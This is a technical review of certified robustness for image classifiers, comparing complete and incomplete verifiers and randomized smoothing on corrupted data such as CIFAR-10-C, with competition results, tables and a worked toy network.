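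A time limit could therefore distort a test on corrupted data. With a 60-second limit on the largest of these networks, a complete verifier would reach 0% certified accuracy on both clean and foggy images, which a reader could mistake for stability. The same limit could make a medium-sized network look brittle in fog when it is not.

The benchmark also has only 100 images, so a figure of 28% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Comparisons between verifiers are more reliable because every verifier received the same images.

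Based on these results, Li and colleagues recommend branch and bound or multi-neuron relaxation for small and medium networks not trained for certification. For large ones, they found no tight method that finishes within a day per image. For a network trained with a particular verifier in mind, they recommend that verifier. They also report that ranking small and medium adversarially trained networks by certified robustness agrees with ranking them by robustness to strong attacks. This finding is for clean images, and it would be worth checking on corrupted ones, because attacks take far less compute than complete verification.

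### How far the figures have aged

Mao and colleagues call the survey's benchmark outdated and say it offers little insight into current methods. They note that the benchmark's best certified accuracy is 89% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, while recent methods exceed 93% and 62%.

The criticism is fair for the benchmark but less so for the survey as a whole. The printed paper contains neither 89% nor 51%; Li and colleagues put the full benchmark results, including those for MNIST, on a website. The paper also has a separate leaderboard of peer-reviewed results up to August 2022, where the best figure for MNIST at 0.3 is already 93.20%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best figure is 60.5% among deterministic methods and 68.2% for a smoothed classifier. Sun and colleagues wrote in December 2021, so they cited a version that predates this leaderboard.

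Leaderboard results are hard to compare because researchers who propose new training methods usually copy the results of older methods from the original papers, which differ in verifier, time limit and care spent on tuning. To fix this, Mao and colleagues retrained all the methods under the same conditions, and much of the apparent progress on MNIST at 0.3 disappeared. The best method's lead over plain interval training fell from 0.52 percentage points in the literature (93.62% against 93.10%) to 0.15 points after equal tuning (93.95% against 93.80%).

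Differences of this size matter little when testing whether a verifier works at all, but they could distort a comparison between clean and corrupted data. Comparing a published clean figure with a new measurement on foggy images would mix the effect of fog with the effects of a different verifier, time limit and training run. The clean figure has to come from the same network and set-up as the foggy one.

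The benchmark of Mao and colleagues is the better source for current levels of certified accuracy. It is narrow, covering eight training methods, one main network design, and changes limited per pixel value, but not smoothing. The survey is still the better source for which kinds of verifier exist and what each requires of a network.

### Unanswered queries and wrong answers

The 2025 competition tested the programs themselves. Eight teams submitted programs, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The remaining seven competed on 16 regular benchmarks, and an extended track had nine more. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all the queries in one benchmark together may take at most six hours. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the scores so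 that the best program on each benchmark gets 100.

One wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen correct ones. A program called CORA answered 11 of 12 queries correctly on a small set of control problems but got the other one wrong, so it finished with −40 points, which counted as zero.

The networks vary enormously. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advice to aircraft, have 300 neurons and five inputs. The two CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the largest network in the extended track has 138 million. (Parameters are the adjustable weights, and a network usually has far more of them than neurons, so these figures are not comparable with the neuron counts above.)

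Alpha-beta-CROWN won, with 2,575 answers in the regular track (1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples). On 13 of the regular benchmarks, it left 99 of 2,417 queries unanswered. Of those 99, 71 were among the 200 CIFAR-100 queries and 27 were among the 180 queries of a benchmark on digits and small photographs. It answered every ACAS Xu query within the 116-second limit, although in the original study of those networks some queries took days and a few never finished. The queries that remain hard are mostly from image classification, which is also where the question about corruption arises.

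In the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, the program certified 100 images, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 open. The certified share is not a certified accuracy for the test set, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, made it harder by removing every image that plain CROWN could certify. An ordinary sample would contain those easy images and so have a smaller share of timeouts.

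Some programs gave wrong answers. Since the true answer to a query is usually unknown, the organisers ask any program that reports a violation to produce a counterexample, which they run through the network. A false proof can be detected only if another program finds a counterexample. Under the strict rule, Kaulen and colleagues count 55 wrong answers for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA, including cases where a counterexample was missing. They repeated the count with a tolerance of one millionth because they had found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The totals then rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. Alpha-beta-CROWN had none under either rule.

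SobolBox samples inputs and searches for violations, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", so it is not a verifier in the sense used here. NNV's results are more troubling. On CIFAR-100 it reported proofs for 190 of 200 queries, although alpha-beta-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200. If those counterexamples are genuine, at most 171 images can be robust, so at least 19 of the proofs are false. NNV also has exactly 19 errors under the tolerant rule. Under the strict rule it had no penalty and took first place on that benchmark. NNV includes a method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may partly explain the errors.

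All of this happened on ordinary test images. A researcher who found a false certificate on a foggy image would need to know how often the same program issues false certificates on clean images before attributing the error to the fog. Benchmarks with known answers help show how often a program is wrong. One consists of 100 logical formulas rewritten as networks, half with a counterexample and half without, and alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right.

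However, the competition cannot separate complete from incomplete methods, because each program runs as a whole. NNV, for example, first searches for a counterexample, then tries progressively tighter approximations, and uses exact analysis only if they fail.

### Which images anyone verified

Li and colleagues describe the usual attacker as one who slightly changes an in-distribution input, meaning one that resembles the training data, so their survey's main definition of an attack does not focus on corrupted data. A global attacker may start from any valid input, and they call verification of deep networks against global attacks a promising research direction. They also mention attacks that shift the whole test distribution by a bounded amount. The certificate for these attacks is an upper limit on the average loss rather than the share of images with a certified ball.

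Of the competition's image benchmarks whose source Kaulen and colleagues describe, most start from ordinary test images. One benchmark shears handwritten digits, but the shear is part of the property being verified, so the verifier has to cover a range of sheared images in a single proof.

The traffic-sign benchmark in the extended track uses networks trained on German road signs and also reports their plain accuracy on signs from Belgium and China. The most accurate network scored 96.45% on German signs, 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs. The 45 verification queries, which cover three images per network at five radii, use only images from the German test set, so the benchmark does not test verification on the Belgian or Chinese signs.

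Mao and colleagues came closer still. They took the networks whose certified accuracy they had measured with MN-BaB and tested them on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, but they reported only plain accuracy on the corrupted images, divided by accuracy on the clean ones. Compared with standard training, certified training considerably raised this ratio for some corruptions of the digits and lowered it for others. Both certified and adversarial training failed on the brightness corruption. The networks with the highest certified accuracy on clean digits did not reliably hold up best under corruption.

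The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy can be higher for a network that makes more mistakes on corrupted images. For example, a network with 90% accuracy on clean images and 72% on corrupted ones has a ratio of 0.8, while one with 60% on clean images and 54% on corrupted ones has a ratio of 0.9. Certified training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so the ratio can favor the networks it produces.

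Another result from Mao and colleagues, on clean data, suggests that certification difficulty depends partly on the image. They counted how many of six MNIST networks, each trained with a different certified training method, could be certified on each of the 10,000 test digits at radius 0.3. None of the networks could be certified on 452 of the digits. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be about zero. Some digits are therefore difficult for all six training methods, but the experiment doesn't show whether blur or fog would increase their number. Mao and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so this could be tested without training new ones.

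## What was measured for randomized smoothing

Sun and colleagues kept the certification procedure fixed and varied how they trained the underlying network. Gaussian training adds random noise to the training images, at the same strength as the noise used later for certification. SmoothAdv also searches for small image changes that mislead the smoothed classifier and trains on the changed images. MACER adds a term to the training objective that rewards large certified radii. For CIFAR-10, all three networks were ResNet-110s, a standard 110-layer design, and none was trained on corrupted images.

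The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, and each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image. These choices limit the certified radius to about 0.95, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's true probability is only 0.99993. An average certified radius (ACR) near 0.5 is therefore about half the maximum. To save computation, Sun and colleagues certified 500 images from each of the 75 corrupted test sets instead of all 10,000.

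### How far the radii fall

Sun and colleagues sorted the 15 corruptions into three groups by comparing the frequency spectra of the corrupted images. High frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels, such as grain, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the whole picture, such as haze. The high-frequency group contains pixelation, JPEG compression and the three kinds of noise. The middle group contains elastic distortion and the four blurs. The low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

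The figures below are ACRs, averaged over the five severities. The group averages for SmoothAdv and MACER are calculated from the published figures for single corruptions.

| Test images | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.411 | 0.426 |
| High-frequency group | 0.435 | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| Mid-frequency group | 0.353 | 0.427 | 0.436 |
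| Low-frequency group | 0.301 | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| Fog only | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Contrast only | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

The networks trained with Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv and MACER all lose about 21% of their clean average certified radius (ACR) on average across the corruptions. They lose 35–37% on the low-frequency group, 57–59% on fog and 66–70% on contrast. SmoothAdv and MACER have larger radii than Gaussian training everywhere, but lose nearly the same proportion.

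The loss is greatest at severity 5. The largest drop for a whole group is 54.0% in both the text and the figure caption of the published version. The 2021 preprint gives 54% in its text but 56% in the caption, a difference that does not affect the argument.

The corruptions in the low-frequency group differ in their effect. Brightness reduces the ACR of the Gaussian network by only 5%, to 0.439. Without fog and contrast, that network's low-frequency average would be 0.393, above its mid-frequency average of 0.353. The same calculation gives low-frequency averages of 0.434 for MACER and 0.410 for SmoothAdv, slightly below their mid-frequency averages of 0.436 and 0.427. The particular weakness at low frequencies on CIFAR-10-C is therefore mostly a weakness to fog and contrast. Sun and colleagues describe it as brittleness to weather-related corruptions, which fits fog much better than snow.

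On ImageNet the losses are larger and occur across more types of corruption. Sun and colleagues used a 50-layer network, noise of 0.5 and 350 images per corrupted set. The Gaussian network's ACR falls 57%, from 0.600 on clean images to 0.256 on corrupted ones. Almost no guarantee remains under fog, where the ACR is 0.013, or under the contrast corruption, where it is 0.027. Even Gaussian noise, the one corruption that resembles the training data, reduces the ACR by 43%, compared with 3% on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues give the usual drop for small images as about 30%. That matches the fall from 0.238 to 0.169 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes, but it is larger than the drop on CIFAR-10-C.

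### The frequency explanation

A benchmark of 15 corruptions could by chance contain low-frequency ones that are unusually hard. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, Fourier sensitivity analysis, which doesn't use the benchmark:

1. Choose one frequency and build a wave pattern that contains only that frequency.
2. Scale the pattern to a Euclidean length of 4 and add it, with a random sign, to each of 200 clean test images.
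3. Certify the altered images and compute their ACR.
4. Repeat for every frequency and plot the results as a heat map, with low frequencies at the centre and high ones at the edges.

A perturbation of length 4 is almost nine times the Gaussian network's clean ACR, so the altered images lie well outside the certified balls of most clean images. For all three training methods, the ACR stayed below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies and was high near the edges.

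Sun and colleagues attribute this to the noise in training. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so fine detail contributes very little. (Sun and colleagues state this law for the amplitude, but amplitude is the square root of power, so it falls only in inverse proportion to the frequency.) Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. In a CIFAR image, whose frequencies run up to 16, the noise's power relative to the picture's is therefore about 16² = 256 times greater at frequency 16 than at frequency 1, and its relative amplitude is about 16 times greater. Training on noisy images should make a network insensitive to fine grain, but it does much less to prepare the network for distortions of the broad pattern.

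The heat maps fit this account, but they cannot confirm it, because all three networks had noisy training images. Testing the cause requires a network trained for certification without noise. The supplement to the published paper contains one, a ResNet-18 (18 layers) certified with CROWN-IBP, which uses no noisy copies in training. Sun and colleagues switched to the smaller network because CROWN-IBP certified practically nothing on the one with 110 layers. They measured certified accuracy at radius 0.25, in percent:

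| Method, same network design | Clean | High | Middle | Low | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 39.1 | 37.0 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 32.0 |
| Smoothing, Gaussian training | 65.0 | 61.6 | 52.9 | 42.8 | 52.4 |
| Smoothing, FourierMix training | 67.8 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 46.2 | 55.7 |

The drop is therefore not limited to smoothing, but the result also weakens the frequency explanation. On the low-frequency group, CROWN-IBP keeps 64% of its clean certified accuracy and smoothing with Gaussian training keeps 66%. If noisy training images were the main cause, CROWN-IBP should have done better, since it trains without them. Perhaps any training that makes predictions stable in a small ball leads networks to rely on low frequencies, or fog and low contrast may be hard for every kind of classifier. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the supplement doesn't report how many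 corrupted images the CROWN-IBP network classifies correctly without a certificate.

### FourierMix and other remedies

FourierMix adds training images altered at all frequencies, to compensate for training noise that may cover mainly the high ones. It converts an image into its frequencies and multiplies the amplitude of each by a random factor close to 1, so that every frequency changes in proportion to its original strength. It also shifts the phases, which determine where the light and dark parts of each wave fall, by random amounts. These shifts are limited because phase carries most of an image's recognisable content. FourierMix then converts the result back and blends it with a geometrically transformed copy. It does this three times for each image and mixes the three blends with the original.

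Sun and colleagues combined FourierMix with a consistency penalty, hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR). This penalises the network when its outputs differ between noisy copies of one image, and also when they differ between the FourierMix versions of that image. The full method reached an ACR of 0.460 on CIFAR-10-C, 26.7% more than plain Gaussian training. To find out where the gain comes from, one has to look at the intermediate versions:

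| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Noise and FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 |
| Noise and a simpler consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| Noise, FourierMix and HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |

The third row accounts for most of the improvement, from 0.363 to 0.439, although it uses an older penalty on noisy copies and no new kind of training image. Adding FourierMix and the fuller penalty brings another 5%. The last two rows have the same clean ACR, so they differ only under corruption. The difference is practically zero for high frequencies, 5% for middle ones and 11% for low ones, the order that the frequency explanation predicts. But the full method still has an ACR of only 0.275 on fog and 0.220 on contrast, 49% and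 59% below its clean value.

On ImageNet-C, the average gain from FourierMix nearly disappears. The simpler consistency penalty alone gives 0.395, and adding FourierMix raises this to 0.399. FourierMix helps on the low-frequency group (0.242 against 0.220) but does slightly worse on the high-frequency group (0.564 against 0.581).

Sun and colleagues also tested the networks on other corrupted sets, since a remedy may suit only one benchmark. AutoAugment, a widely used set of automatically chosen image alterations, does slightly better than Gaussian training on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but slightly worse on CIFAR-10-C̄, which has ten different corruptions (0.304 against 0.314). The full FourierMix method reaches 0.419 on CIFAR-10-C̄. They then built their own benchmark, CIFAR-10-F, whose 192 test sets each concentrate the distortion around one of 16 frequencies, at three strengths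 and four degrees of spread. On this benchmark, the full method's ACR is on average 11.8% higher than that of AugMix, a rival scheme that mixes altered copies of an image, when both use the same HCR penalty. The project's code repository, *FourierMix* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022), offers these test sets for download, so anyone could run another kind of verifier on the same images.

Another possible remedy is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to the corrupted images it receives in use. Sun and colleagues tried two versions. One recomputes the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals, and the other also tunes some of its weights to make predictions more confident. On CIFAR-10-C, both versions slightly lowered the ACR of the Gaussian network, from 0.363 to 0.356 and 0.357. The smoothing theorem requires a fixed network, so Sun and colleagues could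 adapt it only once per corruption type, using 500 images, which they think were too few to correct the shift. The result is therefore weak evidence against continuous adaptation, which would need its own proof of robustness.

All the smoothed networks in these experiments were trained on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead places a separate noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. If the cause is the classifier's noisy training, it might not affect such a system, although the denoiser could still distort a foggy image. The experiments don't include denoised smoothing, so the figures above provide little evidence about it.

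### Wrong predictions or smaller radii

Sun and colleagues' ACR figures combine lost accuracy with shrinking radii. The tables in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* make it possible to separate the two, because they list accuracy next to the ACR. Accuracy here means the share of images for which the smoothed classifier gives the right label and does not abstain. Dividing the ACR by the accuracy gives the mean radius of the correct predictions. For the Gaussian baseline, averaged over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C:

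| Severity | ACR | Accuracy | Mean radius of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 68.6% | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 66.4% | 0.547 |
| 3 | 0.342 | 64.7% | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.319 | 62.9% | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 59.6% | 0.500 |

From severity 1 to severity 5, the ACR falls by 24%. Accuracy falls by 13% and the mean radius of the correct predictions by 12%, so each accounts for about half of the decline. The 12% figure probably understates how much individual radii shrink, because images with small radii are the most likely to become misclassified, and excluding them raises the mean.

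Fog and low contrast show the same pattern more strongly. At severity 5, the baseline classifies 31% of the foggy images correctly, with a mean certified radius of 0.25, less than half the usual size. For low contrast, the figures are 18% and 0.26.

These tables use only 100 images per corrupted set, so a single accuracy figure could be off by up to ten percentage points. The averages are steadier, but only slightly if every set uses the same 100 images. The baseline's clean ACR of 0.424 and accuracy of 76.6% were measured on the whole test set, so comparing them with the severity-1 row would mix the effect of corruption with a difference between samples. The clean ACR is also lower than the 0.461 that Sun and colleagues report for the same type of training and noise, so figures from the two papers should not be compared.

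The CAT-RS training method reduces the training burden on images that are hard for the network and trains on worst-case noise for easy ones. It uses no corrupted images or frequency-based alterations, but its mean ACR on CIFAR-10-C is 0.475, against 0.343 for the baseline. ACR rises from 0.197 to 0.293 on fog and from 0.146 to 0.228 on contrast. Accuracy on these two corruptions is slightly lower than the baseline's (51.4% against 52.4% on fog, 37.8% against 39.4% on contrast), so the entire ACR gain comes from larger radii on about the same number of correct predictions.

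### How much any classifier would lose

Sun and colleagues state that the drop on low-frequency corruptions "points to a methodological shortcoming" and is not caused by the corruptions being too difficult. As evidence, they show that three other networks keep high accuracy across all groups and severities. They chose these networks for being among the best on CIFAR-10-C in RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

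This evidence supports a narrower claim. The three networks, unlike the smoothed ones, had been selected for doing well on these corruptions. More importantly, the comparison is between the three networks' accuracy and the smoothed networks' certified radius. It shows that the corrupted images remain recognisable, so the smoothed networks' wrong predictions are at least partly avoidable. It doesn't show that the radii could have stayed large, because an image can be easy to classify and still lie close to images of another class.

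Suppose a corruption halves an image's contrast by moving every pixel value halfway towards the image's average. Two images with the same average then end up half as far apart. If they have different correct labels and lie a distance D from each other, the robust radii of any classifier that gets both right can add up to at most D, because otherwise the balls with those radii around the images would overlap, and an image in the overlap would need both labels. Halving D halves this limit for every classifier, however it was trained.

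For smoothing, the loss in average certified radius (ACR) at low contrast can be estimated from results on clean images. Doubling the contrast of a half-contrast image restores the picture but also doubles the noise, from 0.25 to 0.5. Certifying half-contrast images with noise of 0.25 is therefore the same task as certifying normal images with noise of 0.5, except that the radii are half as large. (This assumes that the classifier can infer the average brightness, which is easy even from a noisy image.) *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* reports that its Gaussian baseline has an ACR on clean images of 0.424 with noise of 0.25, 0.525 with noise of 0.5 and 0.511 with noise of 1.0. A network trained on half-contrast images should then reach about 0.525/2 = 0.26 on them, and one trained on quarter-contrast images about 0.511/4 = 0.13. These are losses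 of 38% and 70% compared with 0.424, even though each network was trained on the corruption it is tested on.

The measured ACR on contrast, averaged over the five severities, was 0.146. A large part of the lost radius was probably unavoidable, though how much depends on the contrast factors in the benchmark. Fog also reduces contrast, so some of the same effect should apply there. These two corruptions produce most of the low-frequency brittleness on CIFAR-10-C, and for them Sun and colleagues' claim holds for some of the lost accuracy but much less well for the lost radius.

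The best evidence that training matters comes from handwritten digits. The same paper tests seven ways of training a smoothed classifier on all 10,000 digits of each MNIST-C corruption, with the same network design and the same noise. On clean digits the seven are almost equal, with ACRs from 0.910 to 0.933. On two low-frequency corruptions their accuracy differs enormously:

| Training method | Clean ACR | Accuracy, brightness | Accuracy, fog |
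|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.910 | 91.6% | 54.7% |
| Stability | 0.914 | 98.1% | 55.8% |
| MACER | 0.921 | 97.1% | 62.2% |
| Consistency | 0.928 | 82.0% | 35.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.932 | 68.7% | 35.2% |
| SmoothMix | 0.932 | 63.1% | 24.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.933 | 64.5% | 35.8% |

Every row uses the same digits, so their difficulty cannot explain a gap of 35 percentage points. The four methods with the largest clean radii also have the lowest accuracy on bright and foggy digits. Training more strongly for large radii on clean digits seems to make the network worse at recognising digits on a changed background, and the clean ACR does not show this.

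The pattern doesn't hold for photographs. On the foggy images of CIFAR-10-C, the accuracy of the seven methods ranges from 38.8% to 53.8%, and Stability, which has the smallest clean radii, is the least accurate.

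## What follows for complete verifiers by logic

A reader can check part of the 2021 expectation without running a complete verifier. The previous section's measurements are for randomized smoothing, but some relations hold for every sound verifier on any labelled test set, clean or corrupted. These relations concern certified accuracy, so they cover only one of the three possible meanings of brittleness, the loss of certificates for correct predictions.

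### One network, one test set, one radius

Fix a network, a labelled test set and a radius ε. In this section, a margin is the score of the true class minus the score of its strongest rival. Each test image then has four numbers:

- the margin at the image itself
- the lowest margin that an attack has found in the ball, with the image itself as one of the candidates
- the smallest margin anywhere in the ball
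- the lower bound on that smallest margin that an incomplete verifier computes

None of these numbers can exceed the one above it. The attack can always fall back on the unchanged image, so it never ends up with a higher margin than it started with. It also can't go below the smallest margin in the ball, and a sound lower bound can't go above it. If the last number is positive, all four are, and counting the images for which each number is positive gives

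certified accuracy of an incomplete verifier ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ plain accuracy.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) gives the first link in terms of margins, where incomplete verifiers compute lower bounds on the exact minimum margin. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes the same relation for whole test sets.

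Tjeng and colleagues measured every link on clean handwritten digits. Their complete verifier settled all 10,000 test images for four small convolutional networks, each trained for a different radius. The incomplete verifier in the last row is the one whose bounds the training had optimised. Converted from error rates to accuracies, in percent, the results are:

| Measure | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
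|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 98.11 | 95.77 | 88.60 | 73.87 |
| Accuracy under attack | 95.89 | 90.46 | 77.30 | 60.78 |
| Exact robust accuracy | 95.62 | 89.32 | 74.21 | 51.02 |
| Certified by the incomplete verifier | 94.18 | 82.50 | 64.97 | 37.51 |

The gaps on both sides of the exact value widen as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.1, the attack overestimates exact robust accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, and at 0.4 by almost ten points. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack is far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one lies almost at distance ε.

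Papers use "robust accuracy" for different rows of such a table. Maleki and Adibi use it for the accuracy an incomplete verifier certifies, which is a lower bound on the exact value. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a paper on attacks that need less compute, uses it for the accuracy that remains under attack, which is an upper bound. For the network at 0.4, the two figures differ by 23 points.

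The chain also requires every tool to work on exactly the same ball. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains how earlier editions of the contest could violate this. The organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input limits by a tiny amount, which in effect enlarged the ball. One program could then prove a property on the exact ball while another refuted it on the enlarged one, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the limits. The network's output may miss the required condition by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample no longer counts against another program's proof.

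### What a fall in plain accuracy implies

The same chain holds, with different numbers, if foggy images replace the clean ones and the network and ε stay the same. If the network classifies only half of the foggy images correctly, no sound verifier can reach a certified accuracy above 50% on them, however long it runs. To that extent, the 2021 expectation follows from logic.

Plain accuracy is an upper limit on exact robust accuracy, but lowering that limit doesn't always lower exact robust accuracy. A loss is certain only if plain accuracy on the corrupted images falls below exact robust accuracy on the clean ones. The MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues certified had 78.82% plain accuracy and at least 64.41% exact robust accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. From these figures alone, a loss of exact robust accuracy would be certain only if a corruption lowered plain accuracy by more than 14.41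 points.

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify for the same network, images and radius, and it is a tighter limit than plain accuracy. *AROID* (2023), a paper on data augmentation, reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C.

### Four ways to lose a certificate

A test image can fail to count towards certified accuracy for any of four reasons:

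1. The network misclassifies it.
2. The network classifies it correctly, but the ball contains a counterexample.
3. The image is robust, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.
4. The image is robust and the verifier could prove it, but it reaches the time limit first.

No sound verifier can certify the correct label for an image that the network misclassifies or that has a counterexample, because these failures depend only on the network and the image. Completeness helps only with images that an incomplete verifier fails to certify because its bounds are loose, and a complete verifier may time out on those.

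Timeouts can cause larger losses than all the other sources together. Xiao and colleagues ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on an adversarially trained digit network at radius 0.1. With an hour for each image, it proved robustness for 19% of the first 100 images; they tried no more because it took so long. They then trained similar networks with a penalty on large weights, set very small weights to zero and removed neurons that were rarely active or rarely inactive. The verifier proved robustness for 91.58% of images with a limit of two minutes each, and the average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to about 6. Plain accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.94%. The networks differ, so their exact robust accuracies may differ too, but the first network is very unlikely to be robust on only 19% of the images, given how well adversarially trained digit networks usually survive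 attacks at this radius.

The losses from loose bounds depend on how well the method suits the network. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compares lower bounds on the margin with the margins an attack reached, for Euclidean balls around digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The linear method with tuned slopes gave extremely loose bounds in almost all cases, and they fell fastest on the largest network. Simple bounds on how quickly the output can change are usually among the loosest, but one did better here because training had kept that rate small. Maleki and Adibi likewise found that a network trained for one relaxation can have lower certified accuracy under another.

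A complete verifier with a time limit also has no fixed place in the chain relative to an incomplete one, because either can certify images that the other misses. Tjeng and colleagues tested a digit network trained with a semidefinite relaxation. Their complete verifier certified 69.19% of images, and the incomplete method designed for that network certified 65.23%. But the incomplete method certified 372 images on which the complete verifier had reached its limit of 1,200 seconds. Together the two certify 72.91%.

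### The example network away from its clean input

The small network used earlier to compare verifiers shows the first two kinds of loss without any interference from the others. Its margin is

m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 4).

For inputs above 2, all three neurons are active and the formula simplifies to m(x) = 3.6 − x. The margin is also positive for every smaller input, so the network classifies inputs below 3.6 correctly and those above it incorrectly. Suppose the clean input is 0, a corruption moves it to 3.2, and a more severe one moves it to 4, while the true class stays the same. Both shifts are larger than ε = 1, so the certificate for the clean input covers neither corrupted input.

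| Input | Margin | Ball | Smallest margin in the ball | Bound from linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.6 | −1 to 1 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| 3.2 (corrupted) | 0.4 | 2.2 to 4.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 (badly corrupted) | −0.4 | 3 to 5 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The network still classifies 3.2 correctly, but every input between 3.6 and 4.2 is a counterexample, and a complete verifier returns one of them. The network misclassifies 4 itself, so a verifier given the true class cannot issue a certificate. The verifier is correct in both cases, and only the network fails on the corrupted inputs.

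No neuron changes sign in the ball around either corrupted input, so linear relaxation gives the exact minimum on both, and a complete verifier can't certify anything more there. Two neurons change sign in the ball around the clean input, so a complete verifier can certify that input although linear relaxation can't.

If the clean input were the whole test set, either corruption would lower certified accuracy under the complete verifier from 100% to 0%. Under linear relaxation, certified accuracy would be 0% with or without the corruption, and a reader might conclude that the corruption did no harm. A complete verifier can therefore make a network look more brittle than an incomplete one does, because certified accuracy that is already low on clean data cannot fall much further.

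With the same network, a corruption can lower plain accuracy and raise exact robust accuracy. The network classifies the clean inputs 3.2 and 3.3 correctly, but neither is robust at ε = 1, so plain accuracy is 100% and exact robust accuracy is 0%. Suppose a corruption moves the first input to 2 and the second to 4. The network classifies 2 correctly, and the margin is at least 0.6 throughout the ball from 1 to 3, so that input is robust. The network misclassifies 4. Plain accuracy therefore falls to 50%, and exact robust accuracy rises to 50%. Fog is unlikely to have this effect, but the chain alone doesn't exclude it.

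### An invented count

The four kinds of loss are easier to tell apart in a larger example. The figures below are invented, and each column describes 100 images:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 20 | 34 | – |
| Correct prediction with a counterexample | 18 | 21 | – |
| Robust | 62 | 45 | 27% |
| Proved by an incomplete verifier | 55 | 30 | 45% |
| Proved by a complete verifier within its time limit | 60 | 41 | 32% |

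Of the 25 certificates the incomplete verifier loses, 14 are due to wrong predictions, 3 to additional counterexamples and 8 to missed proofs, which rise from 7 to 15. A complete verifier with unlimited time would lose only the 17 that come from the network, through wrong predictions and counterexamples. With its time limit it loses 19, because the number of robust images on which it runs out of time rises from 2 to 4.

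In this example, most of the brittleness remains after the switch to a complete verifier, but the incomplete verifier's figures alone would overstate it considerably. The share of certificates that a verifier keeps equals the share of robust images that the network keeps, multiplied by the factor by which the verifier's proof rate (the fraction of robust images that it proves) changes. The network keeps 45 of 62 robust images, or 73%. The incomplete verifier's proof rate falls from 89% to 67%, three quarters of its former value, so it keeps 73% × 75%, or 55%, of its certificates. The complete verifier's proof rate falls only from 97% to 91%.

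The chain therefore orders the levels of certified accuracy but not the drops. If the incomplete verifier had proved 42 of the 45 robust corrupted images, its certificates would have fallen by only 24%, less than the network's own 27%. This would require its bounds to be tighter on the corrupted images, as happened with linear relaxation in the example network.

The counts are also net changes. An increase of 3 in the number of images with counterexamples could mean that 3 formerly robust images acquired them, or that 18 did while 15 images that already had counterexamples became misclassified. With CIFAR-10-C, a researcher can track how each test image's category changes.

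In practice nobody knows the row of robust images exactly, because some queries time out. Suppose the complete verifier finds 17 of the 18 clean counterexamples and 18 of the 21 corrupted ones. Its results for the correctly classified images are then as follows:

| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 60 | 41 |
| Counterexamples | 17 | 18 |
| Timeouts | 3 | 7 |

Exact robust accuracy must lie between 60% and 63% on the clean images and between 41% and 48% on the corrupted ones. These ranges don't overlap, so the network itself is less robust on the corrupted images, by 12 to 22 percentage points. If the ranges overlapped, timeouts alone could explain the whole fall in certified accuracy.

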